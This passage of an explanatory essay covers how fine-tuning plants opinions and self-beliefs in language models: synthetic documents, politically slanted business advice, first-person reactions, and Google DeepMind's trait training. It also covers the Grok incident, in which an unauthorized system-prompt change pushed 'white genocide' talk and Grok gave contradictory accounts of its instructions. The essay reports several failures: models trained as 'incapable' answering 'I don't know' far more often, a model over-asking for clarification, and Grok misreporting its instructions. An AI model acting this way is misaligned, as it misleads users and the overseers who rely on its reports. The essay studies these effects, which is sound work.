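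In the other, they fine-tuned models on SDF documents about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of disease. The models expressed different feelings about these subjects when asked directly, but their behaviour in later tasks and their answers to loosely related questions did not change.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the work of Slocum and colleagues, whose models used a planted oven temperature to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Facts about ovens are enough to estimate that budget, but deciding what to serve at a dinner also depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters, which the documents may not have taught. The two kinds of training also differed in topic and format, and either difference could explain some of the result.

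Fine-tuning can shift a model's political opinions even when the training text does not mention politics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on professional advice about investments, revenue forecasts and pricing, with a slight economic slant to the left or right. Their answers on other political subjects shifted about 75% as far as those of models trained on openly left-wing or right-wing economics. Training on personnel management material with a focus on diversity produced a shift about 90% as large as training on openly left-wing material did. When asked about the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, the model trained on right-leaning business advice replied that it had "hit a nerve".

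A model can also acquire an opinion of itself. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each trained version of a model learned reactions that come from one belief, such as the belief that one is incapable, capable or unlovable. The training text almost never mentioned the belief itself.

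The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians about other things that such a belief affects in people, including how they cope and whom they blame. Each question had six answers, one for each belief, so a model with no preference would choose the answer matching the trained belief 16.7% of the time. After training, the models chose it 31 to 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce this pattern.

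The models' actions also changed. On factual questions they had previously answered correctly, models trained to react as if incapable answered "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained to react as if capable. Wu and colleagues predicted this before testing it. Both groups were trained, so some of the difference may come from the "capable" models becoming more likely to answer.

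How the researchers presented the text also mattered. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift on the questionnaire was 22 points when the model had learned the reactions as its own replies, 17 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. A developer who trains a model on other people's opinions should therefore expect it to adopt some of them, even when the text labels whose they are.

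### Knowing a trait without having it

Developers also train opinions and values into models on purpose. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a research update from June 2026, describes how the company's interpretability team tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits, including knowing when to act and when to ask.

The team used two kinds of text. Documents such as blog posts, emails and research papers described a world in which Gemini already had the traits, and sample conversations showed an assistant behaving that way. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these conversations with the relevant trait in its system prompt, which the team removed before training.

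The team tested whether a model knew the traits by asking it abstract questions, such as what principles a language model should follow. They tested whether it had the traits by putting it in situations unlike the training conversations. In one, the model plays a therapist while a second model plays a client who presses it to confirm a delusion. In another, the model works as an agent under strong pressure to break a rule.

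Training on the documents was much better than training on the conversations at teaching a model to name the traits. But the early models trained on documents could recite the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. Training on the conversations improved behaviour in all four of the team's safety tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. After many weeks of failed attempts, the team used the documents to improve behaviour in most of the tests too, often adding to the gains from the conversations.

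The ICML study found the same gap between what models say and what they do after training on documents. Google DeepMind's later results suggest that the gap can be avoided. The documents that worked best were based on a fuller description, which explained how to weigh one trait against another and when not to follow the description, although the team didn't separately test whether this was why they worked best.

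A model trained on many good examples can also learn an action without learning when to take it. The team once wrote conversations in which the assistant sensibly asked for clarification of a vague request, but the model trained on them began asking for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?"

Many of these failures appear only in long conversations. A model that drops its view as soon as a user objects looks steady in a single-question test. Google DeepMind therefore used a second model to press for a violation over five turns, changing its approach as it went.

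### Grok and South Africa

An operator can try to dictate a model's opinion by writing it into the system prompt, without any training. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Police data suggest that attacks on South African farms affect all racial groups and that the usual motive is theft.

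The users had asked about other things. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and another user asked how many times the television company HBO had changed its name. Grok answered, then added a paragraph about South Africa.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt on X, made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", the company said, and broke its internal policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that whoever did it had got round the company's review process. xAI's statement doesn't give the wording of the instruction.

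Grok gave conflicting accounts of its instructions. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that when *Fortune* asked for an explanation, Grok replied that xAI had directed it to accept "white genocide" as real and that this instruction conflicted with its design. But when the broadcaster CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok answered no, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

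The two answers can't both be right. A model can read an instruction that is in its context, so its report is some evidence of what the instruction says while the instruction is there. After the instruction is removed, the model can only guess from the question and any posts or articles it can find. xAI's statement supports Grok's claim that there was an instruction on the subject, but nothing beyond Grok's own account confirms that the instruction was to accept the genocide as real.

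If it did, it worked badly, since Grok wrote in the reply about HBO that courts and experts attribute the attacks to ordinary crime, and that it was sceptical of both narratives. The instruction affected what Grok talked about much more than its stated opinion. It may have shifted that opinion part of the way, because there is no good case for scepticism about both sides here. By 15 May, Grok was calling the claim widely debunked, as one would expect if only the prompt had been changed and not the weights.

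An instruction to hold an opinion gives a model no reason to think the opinion is true. Google Cloud's recommended prompt for Gemini likewise gives no reason to believe its contents. Anthropic's notice to Claude about Anthropic's suspended models at least reported an event and gave a source.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch for incidents around the clock. Publication makes it easier for outsiders to notice the next dictated opinion if someone puts it in the prompt. It would not reveal one that came from training, where even business advice can carry a political slant.
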